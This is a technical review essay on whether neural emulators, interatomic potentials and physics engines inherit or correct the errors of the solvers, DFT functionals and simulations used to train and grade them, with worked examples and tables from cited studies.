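One would expect an emulator to be at best as accurate as the solver that produced its training data. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, showed that it can be more accurate. (Köhler's thesis, under the other spelling of the name, includes this work.) They define the *superiority ratio* after a given number of steps as

superiority ratio = emulator's error ÷ training solver's error

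with both errors measured against a more accurate reference. Below 1, the emulator is better than its solver.

They distinguish two forms of superiority. In *state-space superiority*, the emulator is better than the solver from the first step, on states unlike those in the training data. In *autoregressive superiority*, the emulator is no better than the solver at the first step but becomes better as each uses its own output as the next input.

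An example small enough to work by hand shows how the first form arises. Take an implicit upwind solver for the advection equation, with a time step so long that the pattern should move three cells per step (γ = −3 in Koehler and Thuerey's notation). Describe a wave by its *relative mode* φ, the number of wavelengths per cell, so that φ = 0.10 means a wave ten cells long. Each step of the solver multiplies the wave's amplitude by

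1 / √(1 + 48 sin²(πφ))

The correct factor is 1 for every wave. Now fit an emulator with only two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

new value = *a* × old value in the cell + *b* × old value in the upwind neighbour

Suppose the emulator is trained only on waves with φ = 0.05. Matching the solver's amplitude and shift on these waves gives *a* = −0.785 and *b* = 1.380. The emulator then multiplies the amplitude of any wave by √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ab* cos(2πφ)).

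| Relative mode φ | True amplitude after one step | Solver | Emulator | Superiority ratio (amplitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 | – |
| 0.05 (training) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.215 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.47 |

On the training waves, the emulator reproduces the solver's error exactly. At φ = 0.10, its amplitude error is about a fifth of the solver's. It moves the wave 1.9 cells, while the solver moves it 1.3 and the correct distance is 3. The emulator therefore improves on the solver less in position than in amplitude, and the ratio of its combined error to the solver's is 0.76.

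The emulator has not learned that advection preserves amplitude. As waves get shorter, the solver's amplitude factor falls, while the emulator's formula makes its factor rise. The emulator's factor reaches the correct value near φ = 0.126 and keeps rising, so the emulator is accurate only near that value. The solver preserves a constant state perfectly, but the emulator reduces it by 41% in one step.

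At φ = 0.20 the emulator applies the factor of 1.36 at every step, so its error compounds in long runs. Its amplitude is more accurate than the solver's for the first two steps and less accurate from the third step on. After ten steps the emulator's wave is about 22 times too large, while the solver's has almost vanished. The shortest waves the grid can hold grow by a factor of 2.16 per step, so even a trace of them would soon dominate the solution.

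Koehler and Thuerey derive similar results for two other equations. One is the diffusion equation, which describes how heat spreads. Their emulator for it has the form of an explicit solver but learns from an implicit one. With their diffusion parameter set to 0.5 and training at φ = 0.15, their formulas show that a wave at φ = 0.30 shrinks in one step to 0.41 of its height in the exact solution, 0.60 in the implicit solver and 0.46 in the emulator. As with advection, the emulator improves on the solver for waves shorter than those in training.

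For the Poisson equation, which gives a steady state such as the electric potential around fixed charges, the emulator improves on the solver at longer waves. The solver's main error here comes from stopping before the iteration has converged, and this error is largest for long waves. After ten iterations, the solver reaches 88% of its final value at φ = 0.10 but only 39% at φ = 0.05. An emulator fitted to the solver's output at φ = 0.10 has a single adjustable number, which scales every wave to 88%, including those at φ = 0.05.

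### Results with neural networks

Koehler and Thuerey then trained neural networks on 300 single steps of the advection equation, all starting from one long wave. They tested four architectures: a convolutional network, in which each output depends on nearby cells; a dilated ResNet, which extends that reach by skipping cells; a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which works on waves that span the whole grid; and a transformer, in which every cell can influence every other.

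When the test runs started from the same kind of wave, nearly all the networks became more accurate than their solver after some initial steps. This happened with both the implicit solver and the more accurate explicit one, for which the two-number emulator can only reproduce the solver exactly. Long runs make the two forms of superiority harder to distinguish because, as Köhler notes, the emulator reaches states that its training data do not cover. In the implicit test, the solver shrinks the wave to about 31% of its height over 50 steps, but the training data contained only the first step.

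Test runs that started from a mixture of five waves were harder. Koehler and Thuerey report that only the convolutional network extrapolated as well as the linear emulator. If its reach was too short, so that its output depended on too few cells, it could not learn the motion. The ratio after ten steps was lowest, at 0.73, with a reach of 4 cells, and rose to 0.82 with a reach of 11. Restricting the FNO also lowered the ratio, which was 0.59 when the network could use two wave modes and 0.88 when it could use twelve. In both cases the ratio at the first step was about 1, so the gain built up over the run.

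A harder test used the Burgers equation, in which the speed of the flow depends on the flow itself, so faster parts catch up with slower ones and form a steep front, or shock. The training solver performed only one iteration per step, which made its shocks move at the wrong speed. The networks trained only on the smooth states before any shock formed. The table gives the median superiority ratio over 30 training runs and includes a UNet, a convolutional network that works at several resolutions.

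| Superiority ratio on Burgers | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| FNO | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

Two of the networks kept their advantage for ten steps, two lost it, and the transformer never had one. The advantage also depended on the solver's accuracy. For the UNet, the lowest ratio was 0.85 when the solver performed one iteration per step and 0.97 with two. With three or more iterations, the network never outperformed its solver.

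The reference in this test came from the same solver on the same 60-point grid, with the iteration run to completion. The ratios therefore show that networks can partly correct for unfinished iteration. They do not show whether the networks also corrected the errors from the grid and the time step, because the reference contains those errors too.

### Networks that learn the truncation error

*What You See is Not What You Get* (Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller, 2024) is an earlier and more pessimistic study of *neural PDEs*, in which a network replaces one term of an equation and a conventional scheme computes the rest. Mohan and colleagues argue that the network learns the truncation error of its training data along with the physics, and that good extrapolation often depends on the hybrid's scheme having the same error. Many researchers expect such hybrids to extrapolate well because most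 of the physics is built in.

Their first test used the Burgers equation, with a network in place of the diffusion term. The solver that generated the training data used a first-order upwind scheme for the advection term. One hybrid used the same scheme, and the other used a sixth-order scheme, which is normally much more accurate. Both learned from a single run that started from a step of height 2, and the researchers tested them on steps of height 3 to 15.

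The hybrid with the matching scheme stayed stable, although its error grew with the step height. The hybrid with the sixth-order scheme was worse even on the training run, where it produced false oscillations, and it broke down completely at height 13.

The size of the numerical diffusion helps explain this result. With the study's 100 grid points, the first-order scheme adds diffusion of about 0.063 where the flow speed is 2. The physical viscosity was 0.03, so about two thirds of the diffusion in the training data was numerical. The numerical diffusion grows with the flow speed, reaching about 0.31 at a speed of 10. The matching scheme adds this diffusion automatically. With the sixth-order scheme, the network has to add it, and a single run from height 2 does not show how it should grow for higher steps.

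The second test used a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for tsunamis near the equator. The network replaced the advection term, and the two hybrids differed in how they computed the third derivative, which makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds. Both were trained on one run and then predicted runs with other starting waves. Again, the hybrid with the matching second-order scheme had smaller errors than the one with a sixth-order scheme, though both became less accurate away from the training conditions.

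Mohan and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require the correct answer. They compute the model's *Jacobian*, a matrix that describes how tiny changes in the input change the output. The size of its largest eigenvalue shows how fast small errors can grow. If a model that predicts one step at a time has an eigenvalue whose size is greater than 1, some errors grow at each step.

In the Burgers test on the training run, the largest eigenvalue stayed near 1 for the matching hybrid and rose well above 1 for the mismatched one. For the tsunami equation, the hybrids predicted 100 steps at once, so 1 is no longer the threshold, but larger values still mean faster growth. Under training conditions, the largest eigenvalue was about 20 for the matching hybrid and 60 for the mismatched one. The mismatched hybrid's value reached about 300 when the starting wave was furthest from training.

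This diagnostic detects instability, which is only one kind of inaccuracy. It would flag the two-number emulator above, whose largest eigenvalue is 2.16, but it would not detect the inaccuracy of a perfect copy of the implicit solver, which wrongly shrinks every wave and so never amplifies an error.

The study has two other limits. It trained each hybrid on only one run, to isolate the effect of the starting state. It also graded the predictions against the solver that produced the training data, so part of the matching hybrid's advantage comes from sharing that solver's error. The shared error can't explain the other hybrid's breakdown, which would be a failure against any reference.

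*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (Patel, 2026) provides stronger evidence that ordinary emulators learn truncation error too. Patel fed single waves into trained networks and measured where each output lay on a line from the exact solution (0) to the training solver's solution (1). Networks tend to learn short waves poorly, so a network might blur them in a way that looks like numerical diffusion. To rule this out, Patel trained identical networks on two solvers for the advection equation: an upwind solver, which only shrinks waves, and a Crank–Nicolson solver, which only delays them.

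Both a convolutional network and an FNO scored 1.000 with either solver. The upwind solver multiplied the amplitude of the shorter half of the waves by 0.395 on average, and so did the networks trained on it. The networks trained on the other solver preserved the amplitude and reproduced the delay. An FNO trained on exact solutions learned them almost perfectly, so its architecture did not force it to copy a solver. On the Burgers equation, networks were also closer to their training scheme, by factors of 5 to 27.

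### When a network copies the error and when it corrects it

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in what the networks could represent and in how far the tests went beyond the training data.

A network can copy a solver's error if the error is clear in the training data and the network is flexible enough to fit it. Patel's 4,000 training examples contained waves of nearly all lengths at similar strength, so the networks had little to extrapolate. Koehler and Thuerey trained on one long wave or on smooth early states, so their networks had to extrapolate to shorter waves or sharper fronts. The solver's error grows quickly there, and a network that extends a simpler pattern can end up closer to the true solution than the solver does.

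Koehler and Thuerey's results support this explanation. They tested the linear emulator on a pattern with five waves across the grid and varied the training data. Broader training data, which normally make a model more reliable, removed the emulator's advantage. The superiority ratio was 0.57 after training on a single wave, 0.87 when the training data contained one to six waves, 1.00 with one to seven, and 2.30 with one to twenty.

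A network's architecture affects how well it performs outside its training data. Koehler and Thuerey attribute the success of convolutional networks to their limited reach, which suits equations where each point depends on its surroundings and leaves less capacity for fitting the solver's error. But a restriction helps only if it steers the network towards the physics. Mohan and colleagues used a sixth-order scheme that was more accurate than the solver's, but the network had to compensate for the difference to match the data, and what it learned did not carry over to faster flows.

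Whether a network can be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data also depends on where the solver's errors are largest. For advection and diffusion, they are largest on short waves, so networks trained on long waves can improve on the solver. In the Poisson example, they are largest on long waves, so networks trained on short waves can improve on it. When the solver is already accurate, there is little room for improvement, and any fitting error can make the network less accurate than the solver.

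A network that beats the solver therefore hasn't necessarily learned the underlying equation. It may beat the solver only for some states and a limited number of steps, as in the worked example. Similarly, whether a strong language model can surpass the weaker one that labelled its training data depends on which of the weaker model's errors it can learn.

### Refining the solver to check the reference

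Developers usually score an emulator on further runs of the solver that produced its training data. Köhler points out that the same solver then supplies the training data, the reference and the baseline. As with weather models scored on ERA5, this hides errors the emulator shares with the solver and penalises a model that corrects them. PDEBench, a popular collection of test problems, supplies fixed data without a solver that users can adjust, so they can't tell from the score whether an emulator has learned the solver's errors.

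In the worked example, the training solver's amplitude after one step is 0.42 at φ = 0.10. Against that reference, a copy of the solver scores best, the two-number emulator second and a perfect model last.

The standard check is to run the solver again with smaller cells and time steps. If the answer changes, the original reference was not accurate enough. Halving both repeatedly, while covering the same total time, gives amplitudes of 0.42, 0.46, 0.60, 0.75, 0.86 and 0.93. The sequence is heading for 1, but slowly, and even the last value is too inaccurate to rank the models correctly:

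| Amplitude error, by reference | Copy of the solver | Two-number emulator | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training solver (0.42) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Cells and steps 32 times smaller (0.93) | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Extrapolated from the last two runs (0.99) | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Exact solution (1) | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0 |

Measured against the refined solver, the copy does poorly, but the emulator still ranks slightly ahead of the perfect model. To rank the models correctly, the reference's remaining error has to be smaller than the differences between them. *Richardson extrapolation*, which Mohan and colleagues suggest as a starting point for further work, can reduce that error without another run. For this solver, each halving eventually halves the error, so the remaining error is about as large as the change from the last halving. Adding that change once more gives 0.99, which is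 close enough to rank the models correctly.

Making cells and time steps 32 times smaller multiplies the number of calculations by about 1,000 in one dimension and about a million in three. Developers can reduce the computation by checking only a sample of test cases, or by using a higher-order solver whose error shrinks faster. They also need to tighten the stopping rule for any iteration, because a finer grid does not remove the error left by stopping early. In chaotic systems, tiny differences make even two very accurate runs drift apart, so comparing them point by point is useful only for a limited time. Köhler recommends judging that time by the rate at which the system amplifies errors.

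A second solver that uses a different method can catch other problems. *PDEformer-2* (2025) describes a network trained on many equations using solutions from a solver called Dedalus. Where the network and Dedalus disagreed strongly, the researchers solved the equations again with another solver, FEniCSx. They concluded that the network's worst predictions could be better than Dedalus's worst, because the network's architecture can prevent wildly unphysical results. They also suspect that some of the equations have no valid solution, and that Dedalus returned finite numbers only because of its discretisation errors and safeguards. If so, agreement with Dedalus on those equations would not show that the network is accurate.

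For some purposes, researchers can create training data without a solver. *Method of Manufactured Learning for Solver-free Training of Neural Operators* (2025) chooses a formula for the solution and substitutes it into the equation to find the external force that would make the formula exact. The force and the solution together form a training example without discretisation error. The chosen formulas still have to resemble the states on which the emulator will be used. Exact data can also correct an existing emulator. When Patel trained networks further on just 25 exact examples, they moved from 1 to about 0 on the scale from exact solution (0) to solver (1). Their remaining error then depended on the architecture.

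## Atomic models trained on approximate quantum calculations

Refining a solver brings its output closer to the exact solution of its equation. Most quantum calculations of materials use an approximate equation, so even an exact solution can disagree with experiment. A neural network trained on these calculations learns the same errors.

*Density functional theory* (DFT) computes the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Electrons all repel one another, and tracking them jointly requires too much computation for all but small systems. DFT instead uses the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. DFT is exact in principle, but nobody has a usable exact formula for the *exchange-correlation* energy, the part that covers the quantum effects of electrons avoiding one another. Researchers use an approximation called a *functional* in its place. PBE, published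 in 1996, has been the standard functional for materials for decades. A newer one, r²SCAN, is usually more accurate but takes about four times as long to compute.

DFT also gives the force on each atom, which is the slope of the energy as the atom moves. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a model that predicts the energy and forces directly from the elements and positions of the atoms. Developers train it to match DFT results for many arrangements of atoms, then use it for simulations far too long or too large for DFT. "Universal" potentials cover most of the periodic table.

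### Three gaps between a potential and experiment

A potential can be wrong about a real material for three reasons. It may not match the DFT results it was trained on. Those results may come from a coarse calculation that differs from what the same functional gives at finer settings. The functional itself may also be wrong.

Leaderboards measure only the first gap. Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of potentials for crystals, scores them against DFT energies. The mean error has fallen from 75 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom for M3GNet, a 2022 model, to 17 for the best models of 2026. *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) puts PBE's error against measured formation energies, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements, at 50–200 meV per atom.

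Suppose the potential's error and the functional's error are independent, and treat both as root mean squares. The total error against experiment is then:

| Potential's error against DFT (meV/atom) | Total, if the functional's error is 120 | Total, if the functional's error is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 142 | 110 |
| 17 | 121 | 82 |

Cutting the potential's error by more than three quarters reduces the total error by only 14% with the worse functional. The old potential with the better functional has a lower total error than the new potential with the worse one. If the leaderboard's DFT energies are off by 120 meV per atom, a potential that predicted every measured energy exactly would be given an error of 120 meV per atom and rank below all 49 listed models.

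The best scores are also approaching the size of the differences between DFT databases. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) compared three databases that all use PBE. For metallic crystals, the databases typically differed by 6–8 meV per atom, but a minority of large differences raised the mean to 16–30 meV per atom. Carefully matched calculations on pure elements agree to about 1 meV per atom, so much of the disagreement comes from how the calculations in each database were set up.

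Hart and Pursley then scored fourteen potentials against AFLOW, one of the databases, which none of the potentials had trained on. The best, eqV2, had an error of 18.3 meV per atom, 7 meV less than the runner-up. But eqV2 had barely moved the atoms from AFLOW's positions, while the other potentials had shifted them, which added to their error. When all the potentials used the same positions, the lead shrank to 0.4 meV per atom. The potentials also seemed to fail badly in about 15,000 cases, but where a third database could show whether AFLOW or the potentials were wrong, the error was usually in AFLOW.

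### Coarse calculations

Like any solver, DFT has a discretisation error. For crystals, the error depends largely on how densely the calculation is set to sample the possible electron waves and how much fine detail it allows each wave. Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, ran PBE calculations on 20,000 arrangements of beryllium atoms at six levels of precision. At each level, they trained a potential on half of the arrangements and tested it on the other half.

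| Precision level | Seconds per arrangement | Error of the DFT energies | Potential's error against its own level | Potential's error against level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 497 | 189 | 458 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 15 | 15.3 | 15.5 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 19 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 92 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 996 | – | 7.8 | 7.8 |

(Errors are root mean squares in meV per atom, with level 6 as the converged result. Training put extra weight on forces.)

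At level 1, the energies are systematically too high. The potential learned most of this bias, so its score against its own level makes it look more than twice as accurate as it is. At level 3, the score instead understates the potential's accuracy, and the potential is closer to the converged result than its own training data are. Baghishov and colleagues explain that errors in the forces are nearly symmetric around zero, so they average out, and that the potential cannot reproduce artificial jumps in the coarse energies. When training puts more weight on energies, which have more systematic errors, the level 3 potential's error against level 6 rises from 9.2 to 11.1.

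Level 5 gives practically the same potential as level 6 in a tenth of the computing time, about 260 hours instead of 2,800 on one graphics processor for 10,000 training arrangements. About two hours of level 4 calculations on a carefully chosen subset brought the energy error within 3 meV per atom of the best this type of potential could reach. These savings may not carry over to universal potentials, because the study covers one element and a fairly simple type of potential, and the more flexible versions of that potential were more sensitive to errors in the training data.

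Coarse settings have also affected widely used datasets. *How Accurate Are DFT Forces?* (Kuryla, Berger and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the forces on all the atoms in a molecule add up to zero, as they must without an outside field. This check does not need a more accurate reference calculation. In the part of the ANI-1x dataset meant to be more accurate, only 0.1% of the arrangements of atoms had a net force below 1 meV/Å per atom (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). The cause was a shortcut in older versions of the DFT software.

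The researchers recomputed 1,000 arrangements from each of four datasets with the same functional and tighter settings. The typical error in a force component was 33.2 meV/Å in ANI-1x but 1.7 in another dataset, SPICE. Good universal potentials have force errors as low as 10 meV/Å. If the errors in ANI-1x are random, a perfect potential would score 33.2 against it and a potential with a true error of 10 meV/Å would score 34.7, so their scores would barely distinguish them. Most of the top models on Matbench Discovery train on OMat24, which has a similar problem. In one high-temperature subset, 65% of the arrangements exceed the limit for the net force. But even a small net force doesn't prove that the forces are right, because errors on different atoms can cancel.

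All of these errors shrink with finer settings, but the functional's error does not. Baghishov and colleagues' level 6 calculates PBE's prediction for beryllium very precisely, but that prediction may still be wrong. Hansen, Mortensen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware electronic density-functional distributions*, measured this kind of error on 222 molecules. PBE's error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms was 179 meV per atom, mostly because PBE binds atoms too strongly. A weighted mixture of five functionals, fitted to reference data, reduced the error to 90 meV per atom.

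### Replacing PBE with r²SCAN

Shinagawa and colleagues tested how a better functional affects a universal potential. They trained their potential, PFP v8, on 60 million PBE calculations and 3 million r²SCAN calculations, each labeled with its functional. Users choose which functional the network imitates, so the comparison uses the same network for both, though the r²SCAN dataset is smaller and covers fewer kinds of structure.

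| Mean error | PBE | PBE with corrections | r²SCAN | r²SCAN with D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy of 1,100 crystals (meV/atom) | 162 | 121 | 80 | – |
| Molecular energies (kcal/mol, weighted) | 15.4 | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Surface energy of eight metals (J/m²) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Melting points (K) | 279 | – | 133 | – |

For crystals, the corrections are adjustments from the Materials Project, a large DFT database. For molecules and surfaces, the correction is D3, a formula that adds the weak long-range attraction between atoms. The row for molecules uses more accurate quantum calculations as its reference, and the other rows use experiment.

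r²SCAN is better in every row, but part of its advantage over plain PBE disappears once PBE has its usual corrections. On surfaces, PBE with D3 nearly matches r²SCAN without it. For crystals, DFT calculations with r²SCAN also have a mean error of 80 meV per atom, so a closer fit to r²SCAN would probably do little to improve agreement with experiment.

Two errors in PFP v8's predictions show why it matters whether an error comes from the functional or from the model's fit to it. Both versions of PFP v8 predict that gold melts at about 830 K and platinum at about 1,570 K, but the measured values are 1,338 K and 2,045 K. For gold, an earlier potential trained on PBE gave 972 K, so the functional seems to account for most of the error and PFP's imperfect fit for the rest. For platinum, an earlier study using a functional of the same type as PBE reproduced the measured value, so Shinagawa and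 colleagues attribute the whole error to the fit.

Most of the researchers work for Preferred Networks, the company that develops PFP, which is available through a commercial service called Matlantis. Their follow-up for version 9, *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (Shintani, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), includes a less favourable result. It compares the r²SCAN version with 36 measured energies of molecules and atoms sticking to metal surfaces. The model's mean error was 354 meV, against 333 for ordinary PBE calculations. It was more accurate than PBE where the attraction is weak, but where chemical bonds form its error was 361 meV against PBE's 254, and it overestimated the binding in all 23 cases. Adding D3 improved the results for the weak cases and worsened them for the strong ones. The note gives no r²SCAN calculations for these systems, so it is unclear whether the errors come from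 the functional or the network.

No outside group seems to have published a test of PFP v8, but others have compared the two functionals in their own potentials. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained separate potentials on PBE and r²SCAN data. With r²SCAN, the error in the measured spacing of atoms in solids fell from 0.08 to 0.03 Å, and the error in stiffness fell by more than a third. The energy needed to separate a solid into atoms was no more accurate, and for molecules it was less accurate. However, DFT with PBE is about twice as accurate on these energies as the potential trained on it, so that comparison mostly reflects the potentials' poor fit. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) also reports that r²SCAN agrees better than PBE with measured heat conduction.

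Comparing a potential with experiment does not by itself identify the source of its errors. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested universal potentials on about 1,500 measured minerals. Even the best had density errors above the 2–3% acceptable in practical work, and these could come from the potentials, the functional or both. Orb's errors in elastic constants, however, clearly came from the potential itself. It completed every simulation, but these errors exceeded 80%, while other stable potentials trained on DFT data were mostly off by 20–45%.

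### Uncertainty measured against experiment

Developers often estimate a potential's uncertainty by training several networks on the same DFT data and measuring how much their predictions differ. This difference does not measure the functional's error, because all the networks share it. Kellner and colleagues instead combined potentials trained on data from five functionals: PBE, two variants of PBE, r²SCAN, and r²SCAN with D3.

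Each prediction is a weighted sum of the five, with weights that add up to 1. The method, which Hansen and colleagues had developed for DFT itself, fits a whole distribution of weights. Every set of weights gives a prediction, so the distribution yields both a mean prediction *ȳ* and an uncertainty σ for each property. For measured values *t*, the fit minimises

Σ (*t* − *ȳ*)²/σ² + Σ log σ²

The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, and the second penalises large uncertainties. For a group of predictions with the same σ, the best σ is their root mean square error against the measured values. The stated uncertainty therefore covers both the functional's error and the potential's misfit.

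Hansen and colleagues explain that a standard Bayesian fit would not work because it assumes that some set of weights is exactly right and that the remaining errors are noise. The uncertainty then roughly halves each time the data quadruple, although none of the functionals has become more accurate.

Kellner and colleagues calibrated the weights on reference energies for 222 molecules and on the measured binding energy, atomic spacing and stiffness of 44 solids, excluding some outliers. On values held out of the fit, the uncertainties were about the right size for three of the four properties. For the binding energy of solids, the smaller uncertainties were too small by about a factor of two.

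A harder test used the density and atomic structure of 21 liquids, mostly molten metals, although the calibration had included no liquids. The mean prediction had a root mean square density error of 0.44 g/cm³, compared with 0.56 for the PBE potential and 0.44 for the one trained on r²SCAN with D3. Almost all of the central weight was on that last potential, so the ensemble is no more accurate than its best member, but its uncertainty estimates help show where predictions are likely to fail. The stated uncertainty rose with the actual error over more than a factor of ten, and was small for sodium and nickel and large for manganese and chromium. The researchers obtained nearly the same uncertainties for liquid gallium with little extra computation by sharing most of the network between functionals and reusing one simulation.

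The ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. For carbon and vanadium, the five potentials agreed closely on stiffness but were far from the measured values. Kellner and colleagues removed both solids from the calibration as outliers, which made the fit more robust but also removed examples of the overconfidence that a user would most want to know about. All five functionals are also related, because the researchers relied on existing datasets. Adding less similar functionals would make shared errors less likely.

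### Limits of experiment as a reference

Experimental measurements have errors too. Della Pia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and efficient machine learning interatomic potentials for finite temperature modeling*, computed the energy needed to turn 23 molecular crystals into gas. They treated the atoms' motion in three ways, from a simple approximation to a full quantum simulation. The mean errors against experiment were 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 kJ/mol, with the largest error for the most complete treatment. But each mean had an uncertainty of 0.8–0.9 kJ/mol, and published measurements for a single crystal can vary by as much as 20 kJ/mol, so the data are too uncertain to rank the three methods. Similarly, PFP v8's error of 0.21 J/m² for surface energies is about as large as the typical uncertainty of the measurements, so further progress would be hard to detect.

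Some of the overconfident predictions for liquids may also reflect bad measurements. Kellner and colleagues point to doubtful data on the structure of molten salt, scandium and vanadium. Earlier publications had questioned these data, which makes the explanation more credible than if the researchers had raised doubts only after seeing the disagreement.

A calculation and an experiment may also describe different conditions. The formation energies from PFP v8 are for motionless atoms at absolute zero, while the measured values include the effects of heat and vibration. For the crystals that Della Pia and colleagues studied, treating the atoms' motion more fully usually changed the result by about 4 kJ/mol, but by 11 kJ/mol for succinic acid, a molecule that twists freely as a gas.

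The greatest limitation is that there are few measurements. Shinagawa and colleagues had 1,100 measured crystals for testing and 3 million r²SCAN calculations for training. When version 9 added 26 elements, the experimental dataset contained formation energies for compounds of only 15 of them. Measurements are therefore more useful for choosing a functional and calibrating its uncertainty than for training a universal potential directly. More accurate quantum methods can fill some of the gaps. Della Pia and colleagues used one such method, quantum Monte Carlo, to choose their functional and to correct the largest part of the energy.

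## Robots and predicted motion graded by physics engines

Measurements are scarce in robotics too. Every real trial of a *policy*, the model that chooses a robot's actions, requires a robot and someone to reset the scene. Developers therefore run most tests in a *physics engine*, a program that simulates moving objects for games and robotics. Some researchers now also use these engines to grade *video world models*, neural networks that generate video of what happens next in a scene.

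### How an engine moves objects

Engines treat most hard objects as *rigid bodies*, which can move and turn but never bend. Time advances in steps of a few milliseconds. In each step, the engine does roughly the following:

1. It adds up forces such as gravity and the push of motors, and works out how they change each body's velocity and spin.
2. It finds the bodies that touch or overlap.
3. It calculates the contact forces that keep bodies from passing through each other and the friction that resists sliding.
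4. It moves each body according to its new velocity.

Physics engines solve the same well-understood equations when objects aren't touching, but they approximate contact. Real objects push each other apart by deforming slightly, often for less than a millisecond, but a simulated rigid body can't deform, and the engine's time step is usually longer than that. Friction is also hard to simulate because it changes abruptly when an object starts to slide.

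Engines therefore replace real contact with a rule that a computer can solve quickly. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared three engines with different rules:

- Drake lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart like a damped spring. If the overlap is δ and grows at speed *v*, the force is *k*δ(1 + *bv*), where *k* sets the stiffness and *b* the damping.
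- MuJoCo also softens contacts, and finds all the contact forces together by solving an optimisation problem that has only one solution. The softening can make objects creep when they should stick.
- Bullet treats bodies as fully rigid. It corrects one contact at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for a limited number of rounds. If the answer has not settled by then, a spring-like correction removes the remaining overlap.

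A stiffer spring behaves more like a real hard surface but requires shorter time steps. In Drake, a 0.37 kg cube balanced on one corner would sink a third of a millimetre into the table at the stiffness that best fitted the cube experiment described below.

### Engines compared with measured motion

Acosta and colleagues used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned friction, stiffness and damping in each engine to match the recordings as closely as possible.

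| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7° | 0.22 |

These errors come from the tosses used for tuning, so they are about the best the engines could do with those three settings. The last column suggests that the tuning partly hid faults in the contact rules. The tuned friction was twice the measured value in Bullet and about half in Drake, presumably because it compensated for another error. A value chosen this way may not suit a different kind of motion.

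The averages also combine many good matches with a few large failures. Sometimes the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced and came to rest on a different face from the real one.

The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. The researchers fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated motion with the real motion during 50 milliseconds around the landing. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of the motors and gearboxes. Both engines reproduced the vertical speed of the robot's pelvis well. MuJoCo, the least accurate engine on the cube, had a lower overall error than Drake here, although the two engines used slightly different models of the robot. When Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated robot twisted more than the real one. Acosta and colleagues suggest this is because both engines apply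 contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting the way a patch of rubber sole can.

*GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much broader comparison, reports less favourable results. It used motion capture to record about 1,560 trials in 22 families of experiments with rigid objects, rope, cloth and foam. It simulated 14 of these families in three current engines: Isaac Sim, which uses PhysX for rigid bodies; Newton, which uses MuJoCo for them; and Genesis, which has its own method. The simulations used the objects' measured properties and left the other settings at their defaults.

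The score is the simulation's root mean square distance from the average real trajectory, divided by a typical real trial's distance from that average. A score of 1 means the simulation is as close to the average as a typical repeat of the experiment would be.

| Error relative to the scatter of real trials | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
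| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Solid falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Wedges and pyramids falling | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Cloth stretching | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Cloth flung quickly | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Foam shearing | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
| Foam bending | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

Isaac Sim did best on most of the rigid contact tasks and Genesis on most of the foam ones, but all three engines did badly on the bouncing ball and on every foam task. Default settings probably explain part of these poor results, since Acosta and colleagues got good matches only after tuning.

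The scores are hard to compare between rows because they depend on how repeatable each experiment was. Real cubes on the slope scattered about three times as much as those on the turntable, so an engine could be further off on the slope and still score below 1. The flung cloth moved in nearly the same way every time, which inflates all the scores in its row. But this can't explain why Isaac Sim's error on the cloth was 15 times that of Genesis.

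Impacts were hardest to simulate in Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls in which striking one end makes the ball at the other end fly off. In the real cradle, the last ball left with 93% of the first ball's momentum, compared with about 19% in Isaac Sim and 24% in the Newton engine. Genesis produced no valid run. The engines took 180 steps a second, so each step lasted 5.6 milliseconds, much longer than two metal balls stay in contact.

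### Video models and the engine as truth

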